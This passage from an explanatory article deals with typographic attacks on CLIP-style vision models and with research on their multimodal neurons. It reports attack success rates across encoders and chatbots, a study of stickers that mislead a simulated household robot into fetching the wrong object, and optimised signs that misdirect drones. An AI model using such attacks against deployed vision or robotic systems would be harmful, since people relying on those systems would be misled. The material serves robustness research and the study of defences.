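SigLIP, a newer, related model from Google, did somewhat better. It is trained to classify each image and text as matching or not, without ranking them against the rest of the batch. When both kinds of model were trained on the same captioned images, SigLIP averaged 75.8 percent correct and CLIP 69.0 percent, so the change in training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

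Models that cut the picture into smaller patches tended to be more vulnerable. ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 offer the fairest comparison because they are about the same size and both were trained on LAION-2B. ViT-B-32 divides a picture 224 pixels wide into 49 patches and scored 74.7 percent. ViT-B-16 divides it into 196 patches and scored 69.2 percent. Smaller patches may preserve the shapes of small letters. This could also explain why OpenAI's ViT-L-14 scored about six points lower with pictures 336 pixels wide than with pictures 224 pixels wide.

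ViT-bigG-14 is an exception to the pattern. It scored 70.9 percent, better than ViT-B-16, which has slightly bigger patches. The other three LAION-2B models with patches 14 pixels wide scored between 61.9 and 63.0 percent. ViT-bigG-14 is the largest of the four, but Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between size and vulnerability across all 99 models.

The ranking is based only on the models' answers, so it can't show whether the attack depends on multimodal neurons. The ViT-B-16 models share one design but range from 68.4 to 91.8 percent, so researchers could test this by checking whether the more resistant ones contain fewer units that respond to both an object and its written name.

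### Systems that add a language model

Many chatbots that accept pictures combine an image encoder with a language model, which writes the answer. Westerhoff and colleagues tested twelve such systems by asking what a picture showed and offering two options, the object and the word on a handwritten note. All twelve were less accurate when the picture included the note, by 3 to 59 percentage points.

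Four of them were versions of LLaVA, an open system whose encoder is OpenAI's ViT-L-14 with 336-pixel input. That encoder alone scored 33.9 percent.

| System with this encoder | Blank note | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-Llama3, 8 billion parameters | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |

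The largest version named the object in 84.9 percent of the photographs, although its encoder would have chosen the written word in about two thirds of them. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to identify most of the objects. This supports Rohin Shah's suggestion that CLIP may represent both the apple and the note. But LLaVA's language model receives a vector for every patch of the picture, while CLIP's classifier receives only a single final vector. Information about the object could be present in the patch vectors but much weaker in the final one.

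Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger language model. Size can't be the whole reason, since the 8-billion-parameter version did much worse than the 7-billion one. The 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision also scored 71.0 percent, well below the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA.

They also think these systems inherit the weakness from their encoders, but the evidence is mixed. When they replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better in their test, and left the language model and training unchanged, resistance to notes didn't clearly improve and overall performance fell. OpenAI's encoder can't be the only cause, because Google's Gemma 3 uses a version of SigLIP and its 12-billion-parameter model still scored only 52.0 percent with handwritten notes. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 81.7 percent.

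The commercial systems were the most resistant. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, scored 91.1 percent with handwritten notes, about 8 points less than with blank ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 96.8 percent, a loss of less than 3 points. Newer models have replaced both, and neither company has published enough about its system to show where the resistance comes from. The test was also mild for a chatbot, with one note per photograph and no search for the most misleading word or position.

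### A household robot

A wrong label may have more serious consequences if a machine acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied a simulated household robot that has to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. They put stickers with the object's name on tables, chairs and floors along the robot's likely routes. The attacker has to enter the home but doesn't need access to the robot's software, and only has to know what kinds of things people ask it to fetch.

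The robot came from HomeRobot, a standard benchmark that runs in simulation. Its usual object detector doesn't compare pictures with text the way CLIP does, so Iranmanesh and Liu expected stickers to have no effect on it. They therefore added CLIP as a second stage. The detector drew a box around each object and named it, and CLIP then compared the contents of the box with the name of the object the robot was looking for. If the similarity exceeded a threshold, CLIP's answer replaced the detector's.

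If a sticker appeared in the same box as, say, a bottle, CLIP could identify the bottle as the cup the robot was looking for. The robot saved this label in a three-dimensional map of the home and used the map to plan its next steps, so the mistake remained after the sticker was out of view. In some runs, the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object.

The attack succeeded in 40 of the 59 runs that Iranmanesh and Liu analysed, or 67.8 percent. The benchmark has 1,199 runs, but the robot completes only a small fraction of them even without stickers, so they kept only those in which they could clearly attribute a failure to the attack. With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 55 to 78 percent. The figure also applies only to robots that let CLIP overrule their detector, which the standard HomeRobot robot doesn't do. Iranmanesh and Liu point out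 that other research robots do use CLIP to recognise objects, and they confirmed that text could mislead one of them, a navigation program called EmbCLIP.

Iranmanesh and Liu cite CHAI, an attack on real drones and ground vehicles that navigated using systems that combine an image encoder with a language model. They report that it succeeded more than 87 percent of the time. The attack required more than pen and paper, because its designers used a computer to optimise both the wording and the appearance of the signs.

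*Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) describes a defence that switches off selected attention heads. It improves robustness by up to 19.6 percent on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes with misleading text added. Iranmanesh and Liu considered such methods partial and described completely removing the weakness from CLIP and SigLIP as an open problem. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026) proposes another defence, which needs no retraining.

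## Neurons that respond to photographs, drawings and written words

Goh and colleagues explain the attack in terms of individual neurons in the final convolutional layer of RN50x4. Many of these neurons respond to a single theme, whether the image contains a photograph of it, a drawing of it or its written name. The researchers call them multimodal neurons, although the writing is always part of the image.

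The team found such units in every CLIP model they examined, but one of their main tools worked poorly on the largest models, and they couldn't identify why.

### How the researchers examined a unit

The simplest method is to run a large set of pictures through the model and look at the ones that activate a unit most. Michael Petrov built the software for doing this at scale, and he and Gabriel Goh used it to find the Spider-Man neuron. The method doesn't isolate what the unit responds to, because every picture contains many things. A photograph of someone in a Spider-Man costume also contains red cloth, a human figure and probably a street, and the unit might be responding to any of them.

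Feature visualisation generates an image without the incidental background of a photograph, such as a street. A program starts with an image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. The calculation resembles the one used to make adversarial patches, but the aim is a picture that a person can interpret. If the result shows a mask with webbing, both features probably contribute to the unit's activation.

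This works badly for a unit that responds to several kinds of picture, because the program tends either to draw them all at once, which produces nonsense, or to draw only one. Goh therefore developed a faceted version, which steers the image towards a chosen theme such as faces, logos, text or architecture. He first collects pictures that fit the theme and trains a linear probe on an earlier layer to tell them from ordinary pictures. The program then searches for the image x that maximises

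$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here g(x) is the earlier layer's activations, f turns those into the activation of the unit under study, and w is the probe's weights. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ∇f is how much the unit's activation would rise for a small rise in each earlier activation.

The last factor keeps out features that fit the theme but don't affect the unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier layer has one feature for masks and one for smiles, each with an activation of 2 and a face-probe weight of 1. A small rise in the mask feature raises the unit's activation three times as much, and a rise in the smile feature does nothing. The second term is then 6 for the mask and 0 for the smile. A simpler formula that treated all face features equally would give 2 for each, and the program might draw a smiling face that has nothing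 to do with the unit. The researchers tried the simpler formula and got much worse pictures.

To test directly whether units respond to written words, the researchers turned English dictionary words into pictures and recorded which words activated each unit most. Chelsea Voss did much of this work. Each picture showed only a word on a plain background, so a strong response had to come from the letters. The researchers also started from a given unit and used a program to alter a caption step by step until it matched that unit as well as possible. For a unit associated with happiness, the program produced strings containing "smile" and "happiness". The researchers picked the published examples from a set of 28, so these probably show the method at its best.

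All these methods find the inputs that activate a unit most. To study weaker activations too, the team divided the range between a unit's lowest and highest activations into equal intervals and drew a fixed number of images from each. Very high and very low activations are so rare that the team had to check millions of images to fill the outer intervals. Someone who couldn't see the activations then sorted the images into categories by hand. The labeller knew what the unit was supposed to represent and chose the categories accordingly. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images this way, for a handful of units.

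### The Spider-Man neuron

Neuron 244 of RN50x4 responds to Spider-Man. Goh and colleagues compare it with neuron 483 of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Neuron 483 responds to people's faces.

| Picture | Neuron 244 in CLIP | Neuron 483 in InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Spider-Man in costume; spiders | Faces |
| Drawings | Spider-Man in comics and drawings; spider-themed icons | No significant response to drawn faces |
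| Written words | "spider" and some others | No significant response |

The unit's response to the written word is the most informative of these, because the letters of "spider" look nothing like photographs or comics of Spider-Man. The network must have learned the connection in training. A unit could respond to both the photographs and the comics just by detecting the costume's red and blue fabric and web pattern. The unit also responds to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. OpenAI likened it to the "Halle Berry" neuron, a human nerve cell that responds to pictures of the actress and to her written name.

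Researchers chose the name "Spider-Man neuron", but "spider neuron" would fit much of the same evidence. The comparison with InceptionV1 is uneven because the CLIP unit is for a particular character and the InceptionV1 unit is for faces in general. A closer match would be a unit for a particular person in a network trained without captions. Goh and colleagues allow that earlier models may contain multimodal neurons that nobody has noticed.

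### The Donald Trump neuron

The researchers studied a neuron that responds to Donald Trump more thoroughly than most. He is the only person for whom they found a dedicated neuron in every CLIP model. This may be because the training data date from 2019. The researchers suspected that data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well.

The unit responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of Trump, and also to "Make America Great Again" hats and the words "The Wall". The team recorded what was shown in about 650 images from across the unit's whole range of activation. More than 90 percent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him. The activations of these neurons have much thicker tails than a bell-shaped distribution, so such strong responses are rare but do occur, whereas in a bell-shaped distribution they practically never would.

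The unit also responds to people associated with Trump, such as Mike Pence, his vice-president, and Steve Bannon, his former strategist, less strongly than to Trump himself but still noticeably. To compare people fairly, the researchers searched the web for each of eleven public figures "giving a speech at a microphone", removed the pictures without a clear face, and measured the median activation for each person. Keeping the setting roughly constant makes it less likely that the unit was responding to lecterns or flags.

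Some pictures pushed the unit's activation below zero, including those of musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. The first set of labelled images contained only four about black or gay rights, so the team collected ten more for each of the search terms "black rights" and "gay rights" without looking at their activations. These images reliably produced activations roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols, such as the rainbow flag or a photograph of King, had the strongest effect.

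It isn't obvious how the negative values affect the rest of the network. Cammarata's analysis used activations from before the ReLU step, which replaces every negative number with zero. Later parts of the network therefore receive zero whether a picture strongly suppresses the unit or just fails to excite it. Still, the negative values suggest that the unit's inputs encode something closer to a political and cultural scale than to one man's face.

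Goh and colleagues accept this broader reading. They compare their neurons to the topics that language models learn from words that occur together, and treat the person as the strongest of a neuron's many associations.

### Families of neurons

The team sorted selected neurons from four CLIP models into families by hand. The person family includes a Jesus Christ neuron, which responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him and his written name, and a Hitler neuron, which also responds weakly to German food.

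Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, to local architecture, clothing and wildlife, and to the faces of the region's most common ethnic group. When the researchers showed the model an unlabeled world map, these neurons responded to the matching part of it. The regions range from a hemisphere to a single stretch of coast. The researchers counted region neurons by looking at the rendered words that activated each neuron most strongly. In RN50x4, 64 neurons, or 2.5 percent, had only explicitly geographical words among their top five. This count misses neurons that respond to words with looser regional ties, such as "hockey" for Canada, and the researchers estimated the true share at about 4 percent, or as much as 8 percent on a generous definition.

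Dozens of units respond to emotions. The surprise neuron stays active when most of a face is hidden, and it also responds to the written text "OMG!" English has many more words for feelings than CLIP has emotion neurons, and the model appears to represent the rest by combining neurons. The team found that its representation of "bored" was close to a relaxed neuron plus a grumpy one, and "jealous" was close to a success neuron plus a grumpy one. To check this, they raised the activation of the leading neuron in each combination while the model processed a blank image, and the score for the corresponding word went up.

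Other families cover brands, holidays, art styles, religions, colours and fictional worlds. A yellow neuron responds to the colour and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". A few units respond only to text. One responds to the ending "-ing", and its activation falls roughly with the number of letters that must change to turn the text in the picture into the string that activates it most. It still responds when the font size changes or the text is rotated. Goh and colleagues guess that such units help with words the model can't fully read.

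Several units combine themes in ways the researchers found troubling. A unit for the Middle East is associated with terrorism, one for immigration responds to Latin America, and unit 1257 responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

### How many units make sense

Because striking examples may not be typical, the team also checked a sample of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer. They judged 38 of them (76 percent) interpretable. Another 9 (18 percent) were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense on its own. The researchers couldn't yet interpret the remaining 3 (6 percent).

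With so small a sample, the share for the whole layer is uncertain. The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval gives

$$0.76 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times 0.24}{50}} \approx 0.76 \pm 0.12$$

or 64 to 88 percent, which matches the interval the team reported. It covers only the luck of the draw. The researchers made the judgements themselves, and another group might have drawn the line elsewhere. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) names this subjectivity as a general problem of the field, since deciding whether a unit is interpretable usually means that somebody inspects its responses by hand.

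"Interpretable" is also a broader category than "multimodal", since a unit that responded only to photographs of dogs would count as interpretable. Goh and colleagues don't report what share of units respond to photographs, drawings and writing alike, so we can't infer from the 76 percent how common multimodal neurons are.

### What the units leave out

CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with several neurons, often related ones, rather than a dedicated neuron for each person. The Trump neuron, for example, helps represent Mike Pence. Which people and regions get their own neuron also varies by chance between training runs. Every model the team examined had an Australia neuron, but some had no neuron for the United Kingdom and seemed to represent it as part of Europe.

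When OpenAI's staff gave CLIP their own photographs of San Francisco, it often recognised the city and sometimes the neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. But they found no San Francisco neuron, and they couldn't explain the ability as a sum of simpler units such as "California" and "city". They concluded that the information must be somewhere in the activations in a less convenient form, perhaps as a direction, a weighted mixture of many units. A catalogue of neurons therefore doesn't capture everything the image encoder can tell apart.

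Polysemantic units, which respond to unrelated themes, had been found before CLIP. One in InceptionV1 responds to both cars and cat heads, and feature visualisation produced whiskers as well as chrome, which ruled out a single shared shape. In CLIP, the unrelated themes often share some spelling. One unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these conjoined neurons and suggest that the themes overlap in their written form and extend from there to different subjects. They say the overlap might be left over from early training, when the model couldn't yet distinguish the words, or might let the network represent more concepts with a limited number of units. They also acknowledge that it could be coincidence, since each theme has so many aspects that some pair is likely to overlap.

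In one of Noever and Noever's tests, CLIP answered "bee" when shown an apple with "beetle" written on it. Conjoined neurons, if such neurons exist, could cause this kind of error by linking words with similar spellings, but nobody has traced this one to a specific neuron.

CLIP's makers filtered its training data for English, but some neurons respond to other European languages. A positivity neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and even to the Indonesian "Selamat". Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing activates the neuron for the corresponding region, so the model evidently recognises the script, but the researchers found no case in which it connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

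### What the strongest images can show

The images that activate a unit most strongly show what can excite it, but calling it a detector of something also requires knowing its precision and recall. Precision is the share of images above a chosen activation threshold that show the thing, and recall is the share of all images of the thing that exceed the threshold. The strongest images reveal precision at a very high threshold but give almost no information about recall.

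In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly. Under an earlier standard, a unit counted as an object detector if more than three quarters of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same kind of object. One AlexNet unit met this standard because 59 of its top 60 images were Monarch butterflies. But the full set of pictures contained 1,241 Monarchs, so those 59 were less than 5 percent of them, and 72 others didn't activate the unit at all.

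Lowering the threshold catches more Monarch butterflies but also lets in more of the other pictures, which outnumbered Monarchs by about 580 to 1. Even a unit that responded to every Monarch and to only 1 percent of the other pictures would have nearly six false alarms for each correct response. Gale and colleagues also measured what share of a class's pictures activated a unit more strongly than any picture of another class did. The highest share for any unit was 8 percent, again for Monarchs.

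They also tested feature visualisation. For each unit, a program generated 100 images designed to excite it, and volunteers said whether the images had an object in common. At least 80 percent of viewers agreed that they did for fewer than 5 percent of units in the two hidden layers they tested, compared with 59 percent of output units, which training had tied to named classes. When people did see a common object in a hidden unit's images, it usually differed from the object in the photograph that excited the unit most.

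AlexNet wasn't trained on captions, and Gale and colleagues didn't test CLIP, so their low figures may not apply to it. Their standard is also strict for a unit that represents a topic. If the Trump neuron's topic includes his party, slogans and colleagues, then a response to Mike Pence is not really a false alarm. But a unit that represents such a loose topic isn't enough on its own for the model to identify Trump in a picture.

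Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their plots of labelled images show precision and not recall, because a picture of Trump that the unit missed would be lost among the vast number of images with activations near zero. They partly addressed this by searching the web for named people and measuring the unit's response to the results, but they did so for one unit, with clear photographs of faces. The labels for most other units depend on the images that activate them most strongly, feature visualisation and rendered words.

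One of their own units responds to different things at medium and high activation. They called it an East Africa neuron, although the word that activated it most seems to have been "Ghana", a country in West Africa. After labelling more than 400 images, they found that flags, country names and other national symbols produced the strongest activations. Medium activations, which are far more common, came mostly from pictures of people of African descent. Someone who saw only the top images would have concluded that the unit represents countries and missed that in everyday use it mainly reflects ethnicity. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) makes a similar case with a model known to have learned a bias, which was visible in examples from the middle of the range but not in the strongest ones.

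The result can also depend on which dataset the researcher searches. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the examples that most strongly activate a single unit of a language model could suggest conflicting meanings in different datasets. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) argues that one could deliberately build a network in which the photographs that most strongly activate a unit misrepresent what it usually responds to. There is no reason to think CLIP is such a network, but the possibility means that a unit's strongest images alone can't establish what it does.

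These objections matter less for the claim that neuron 244 responds to pictures of Spider-Man and the word "spider" than for the claim that CLIP uses it to recognise Spider-Man. The images and rendered words that excite the neuron most are good evidence for the first claim but weak evidence for the second, which depends on how reliably the neuron responds and how CLIP uses its output.

### Units in vision transformers

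Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, tried feature visualisation on several parts of vision transformers. It produced little but noise for the vectors that attention heads compare and combine (768 entries in the model they mostly used). It worked for neurons in the parts that process each position separately, where the network briefly expands those vectors to 3,072 entries. They suspect that each entry in the smaller vectors has to represent many concepts.

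Researchers found units in CLIP's transformers that respond to themes with no common appearance. The image optimised for one unit resembled skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated it most showed bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. Another unit responded to a disco ball, loudspeakers, a record player and a performer, all related to music. Units in an earlier layer seemed to match phrases from captions, such as "from above". The researchers saw no such units in transformers trained only to classify. The evidence consists of optimised images and ImageNet photographs, so it supports the 2021 finding that units respond to abstract concepts, but it doesn't show that the music unit also responds to the written word "music".

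The term "multimodal neuron" has since acquired other meanings. Ghiasi and colleagues use "multi-modal neurons" for units that mix many concepts, which Goh's team would call polysemantic. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a multimodal neuron responds both to parts of an image and to typed text. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* applies the term to units in a language model that turn image input into related words. When the researchers switched off up to 6,400 of the most influential of these units, the probability of the caption word they were studying fell by 80 percent on average. Switching off the same number of random units had little effect. These last two uses of the term don't concern reading, because the text does not have to appear in the picture.

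Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured what single neurons contribute to the final image vector, mainly in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Neurons in this model have almost no direct effect on that vector and instead influence it through later attention heads. For each neuron, they calculated how much of its output each later head carries to the class token and added up the results. They then replaced these contributions with their averages to see how far accuracy fell.

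The neurons that mattered most were in layers 8 to 10 of 12, and each significantly affected fewer than 2 percent of images. Many neurons encode the same concept. When the researchers averaged out all neuron activations in layer 9, ImageNet accuracy fell to 52.3 percent, but when they removed only the contributions that pass through later attention heads, it fell to 29.6 percent. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which other parts of the network make up for the missing ones. Turning off one neuron therefore reveals little about its role.

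Gandelsman and colleagues also described each neuron with a short list of texts and concluded that the neurons are polysemantic. One neuron, for example, pushes the image vector towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet". To show that this matters, they looked for concepts that share neurons with the wrong answer and had an image generator add them to pictures. When CLIP had to choose between dogs and deer, about 23 of 100 such pictures misled it, compared with fewer than one in 100 when the concepts came from random neurons. In four other tasks, between 5 and 8 of 100 pictures with the shared-neuron concepts misled it.

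The contrast with the 76 percent of interpretable units in RN50x4 is partly a matter of definition. Yachts and cabriolets could count as unrelated concepts or as a single theme of expensive leisure. Another neuron in the same list is associated with snowflakes, extreme weather, frost and Advent, and Goh's team might well have called it a winter neuron. The two groups also studied different architectures and layers, and judged the units differently.

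*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces the judgement with a score for how similar a unit's images are to one another, giving more weight to those that activate the unit strongly. In a test with 71 people, the score matched their choice of the more focused of two sets of images 79 percent of the time. Among the original units of CLIP's ViT-L/14, the highest score in each layer tested was 0.01. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the activations using only a few active units at a time. With no more units than the original layer, the best scores for one common type of autoencoder ranged from 0.57 to 0.73.

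The score doesn't test the 2021 claim, even though it looks very bad for single neurons. The original units here are entries of the class token's vector, and Ghiasi and colleagues had found nothing readable in vectors of that kind. The score is also computed with a separate image model, based on how similar the pictures are. A photograph of a spider, a drawing of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider" look very different, so a unit that responded to all three might score badly because it is multimodal. Human ratings do agree with the score, though. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people found the features that autoencoders extract from vision transformers consistently easier to interpret than raw neurons.

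The most direct evidence on reading comes from attention heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a sparse network with a separate encoder for each head, so that each learned feature belonged to one head. One group of features responded to pictures of the same thing, such as Siamese cats. The other responded to pictures that shared only similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Most features in any one head tended to be of the same kind, although the researchers left some heads unclassified. At this stage of a vision transformer, largely different components process objects and text, whereas the Spider-Man neuron in RN50x4 responds to both the object and its name. The two findings would be compatible if the transformer combined visual and textual information later, in the class token.

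## How the neurons were said to cause the wrong answer

A neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs can make CLIP misclassify a dog only if writing in the picture excites the neuron, the neuron's activation raises the score for another class, and that increase exceeds what the dog contributes to its own class. Goh and colleagues had good evidence from pictures of words that writing excites the neurons. The other two conditions depend on how CLIP turns neuron activations into an answer.

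### From dollar signs to a piggy bank

OpenAI's main example is neuron 1330 of RN50x4, the finance neuron, which responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers also list "price" and "cheap" as words that excite a piggy-bank neuron, presumably the same one. Such a neuron is useful for classifying ordinary photographs because, when it is active, the picture is probably related to money, and "piggy bank" is one of the few ImageNet classes that are.

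A photograph of a poodle would normally leave this neuron almost inactive, but dollar signs written across the photograph activate it. The classifier receives only the activation, which doesn't indicate whether a china pig or a row of dollar signs produced it. The score for "piggy bank" therefore rises, and once it passes the score for "poodle", CLIP classifies the dog as a piggy bank. The neurons that respond to dogs can stay active. This fits the chihuahua picture, in which "Chihuahua" was still the most probable breed after the word "pizza" changed the answer.

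OpenAI wrote that it fooled the model "by forcing the finance neuron to fire". In the published example, the researchers wrote dollar signs on the picture rather than setting the neuron's activation directly. The dollar signs change every neuron that responds to dollar signs, to money or to text in general, so the example doesn't show how much of the error was due to the finance neuron (neuron 1330).

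### Three neurons per class

To see how neurons contribute to a class, Goh and colleagues inspected the linear probe limited to about three neurons per class. With 2,560 neurons and 1,000 classes, a full probe has about 2.56 million weights. The researchers forced all but roughly 3,000 of them to zero, which left few enough for a person to inspect.

The remaining weights made sense. A bird neuron counted towards "bald eagle", "magpie" and "albatross", a string-instrument neuron towards "violin", "cello" and "banjo", and a dog neuron towards several breeds. These groups resemble ImageNet's category hierarchy, although CLIP's training did not include it. Other groups were less conventional, such as water-related classes that shared an underwater neuron.

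Exciting one neuron could easily change the answer in a probe like this, because the researchers restricted each class to a few neurons. The correct class was among the sparse probe's top five for 56.4 percent of images, whereas the classifier in the attack test ranked it first for 74.2 percent of the unaltered photographs. The attack test must therefore have used a different classifier, probably one with many more neurons per class. The sparse probe shows that a few neurons per class are enough for a crude classifier, but not how much the better one relies on them.

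### How a typed label gives weights to the neurons

Zero-shot classification has no trained weights for each class, so Goh and colleagues needed another way to connect neurons with labels. They approximated CLIP's score for an image and a text as

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{x^{\top} W\, t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

Here x is the list of activations in the last convolutional layer, with one number per neuron, and t is the text encoder's vector for the label. W is a fixed table of how strongly each neuron counts towards each entry of the text vector. The ⊤ turns x from a column into a row so that the product is a single number, and the double bars mean a vector's length.

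Multiplying W by t gives one weight for each neuron, so neuron n contributes its activation times its weight, x_n(Wt)_n. The researchers used these weights to find which neurons CLIP connects with emotion words. The neurons connected with "powerful" included one for lightning, and those connected with "embarrassed" included one for the years 2000 to 2012. Some connections were more troubling, such as the one between "pressured" and Asian culture.

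The same formula gives a more exact version of the 2021 explanation. Suppose that writing on a picture changes the activation of each neuron n by Δx_n. If we ignore the small change in the length of x, the label's score changes in proportion to

$$\sum_n \Delta x_n\,(Wt)_n$$

For "piggy bank", one term in this sum belongs to neuron 1330, the finance neuron. If that term makes up most of the total, the finance neuron explains the attack. But hundreds of neurons that each contribute a little could produce an equally large total. In an invented example, the finance neuron's activation might rise by 6 and have a weight of 0.5, contributing 3. If another 300 neurons each contributed 0.01, they would also add 3, and switching off the finance neuron would remove only half of the effect. Goh and colleagues don't report how the total divides for any of their attacks.

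### What the approximation leaves out

The formula treats the image as one list of activations and ignores how the attention layer weights the positions. Because those weights depend on the activations, a neuron can affect the result both directly and by changing how much each position counts. Goh and colleagues called their simplification "somewhat extreme" and pointed out that the attention step becomes linear, apart from a constant, if the activations are the same at every position.

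An apple with a note on it doesn't fit that condition well, since the neurons that respond to writing should be active mainly where the note is. A photograph with eight copies of a word spread across it fits better, so the formula may describe the automated attack better than the handwritten one. The formula also divides by the length of x, whereas CLIP divides by the length of the final image vector, but this doesn't affect the ranking of labels for a given picture.

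Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, worked out the last step exactly. The attention layer has several heads, each with its own weights for the positions, and the final image vector v is

$$v = \sum_n \sum_h \sum_i a_i^h\, z_{i,n}\, r^{n,h}$$

In this formula, z_{i,n} is the activation of neuron n at position i. One extra position holds the average of the others. The weight that head h gives to position i is a_i^h, and r^{n,h} is the direction in which head h moves the image vector when neuron n is active. So a neuron has a separate direction for each head, whereas it has only one in the 2021 formula.

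To see how much this matters, Bu and Gandelsman replaced the neurons' contributions in RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4, with simplified versions. ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7 to 66.9 percent with one direction per neuron, but only to 70.0 percent with four. It didn't fall with one direction for each pair of neuron and head. A single direction per neuron is therefore a fair approximation for ordinary photographs, but Bu and Gandelsman didn't test pictures with misleading text.

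They also found that a neuron can have different effects through different heads. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head was largest for clothing with butterflies on it. If the finance neuron works similarly, dollar signs and piggy banks could activate the same neuron but affect the answer partly through different heads. The shared neuron would then explain less of the attack.

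When Bu and Gandelsman kept only the most important tenth of the neurons' contributions and replaced the rest with averages, accuracy was nearly 38 percentage points lower than when they kept the most important tenth of the neuron-head pairs. The information CLIP needs for ImageNet is evidently not concentrated in a small, fixed set of neurons. The answer for any one picture may still depend on only a few neurons, if those neurons differ from picture to picture.

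### What the choice of words shows

Some attack words support the explanation better than others, depending on how they were found. The researchers found "trash", "$$$" and "meow" through neurons that seemed sensitive to text, and took words such as "iPod", "pizza" and "shark" from the ImageNet class names.

The words from the class names are weaker evidence for the neuron explanation. CLIP learned from captions that can repeat the words in a picture, so a picture of the word "pizza" should lie close to the typed label "pizza" even if no neuron connects the word with the food. In zero-shot classification, that match alone could be enough for the attack to work.

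Plain matching does not explain why "$$$" or "meow" works, and Goh and colleagues predicted these attacks from how the neurons responded. They noticed that one neuron responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and predicted that dollar signs would make CLIP answer "piggy bank". This worked on about a third of the test photographs, and the word "trash" worked much more often in its own attack. These results support a link through meaning. They would be stronger evidence if we knew how many neuron-based predictions had failed, but the researchers report only attacks they found reasonably effective.

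The published success rates for "trash", "shark", "meow" and "$$$" come from linear probes, which are never given class names. A probe learns "great white shark" from photographs of sharks, few of which are likely to contain the word "shark". To produce that answer, the written word must activate some of the same features in the image encoder as the animal does. This makes "shark" better evidence than its origin in a list of class names suggests. "Trash" is less clear, because real waste containers sometimes have the word on them.

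Even so, a shared feature could be spread across many neurons. Goh and colleagues also compared the whole pattern of activations for different written words. They first subtracted the average over 10,000 English words, because many activations reflect only that the picture shows black text on a white background. Without this step, one pair of words had a cosine similarity of about 0.98. After it, the words closest to "Jesus" included "Christ", "God" and "Bible", and those closest to "Xbox" included "gaming" and "Nintendo". The pattern thus reflects a written word's meaning, so an attack that relies on that meaning could work through many neurons at once.

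The neuron behind "trash" also responds to necklaces. If it were the only neuron that mattered, the word might produce "necklace" as well as "waste container", depending on the weight the probe gives the neuron for each class. But the probe classified nearly all the photographs as "waste container", so other neurons probably helped to distinguish the two classes.

### Switching a neuron off

Ablation is the most direct test of the explanation. An experimenter would take photographs with "$$$" written on them and reset only neuron 1330, the finance neuron, to its activation in the same photographs without the text. If that neuron causes the error, far fewer of the attacks should succeed. As a control, the experimenter would reset randomly chosen neurons whose activations had changed by a similar amount, to check whether this stops as many attacks. The experimenter could also raise neuron 1330's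 activation in a photograph without text and see whether "piggy bank" becomes the top answer.

Goh and colleagues report no test in which switching off a neuron stopped an attack. The closest they came was raising the activations of emotion neurons on a blank image to check the product formula. The result confirms that these neurons can affect a text's score in the expected direction, but a blank image contains no object whose score the text would have to beat.

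RN50x4 should be convenient for such a test because only the attention layer comes after the neurons in question, which leaves less opportunity for the self-repair that Gandelsman and colleagues found in a vision transformer. Other neurons in the same layer may still carry the same information, and the test would also show whether they do.

No one appears to have published it. The nearest experiment is a master's thesis by Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, which studied ten neurons in the same layer of RN50x4. Bocini set each neuron's activation to zero, then doubled it, and measured how far the final image vector moved. If E is the original vector and E_λ is the vector after multiplying the neuron's activation by λ, the measure of its effect is

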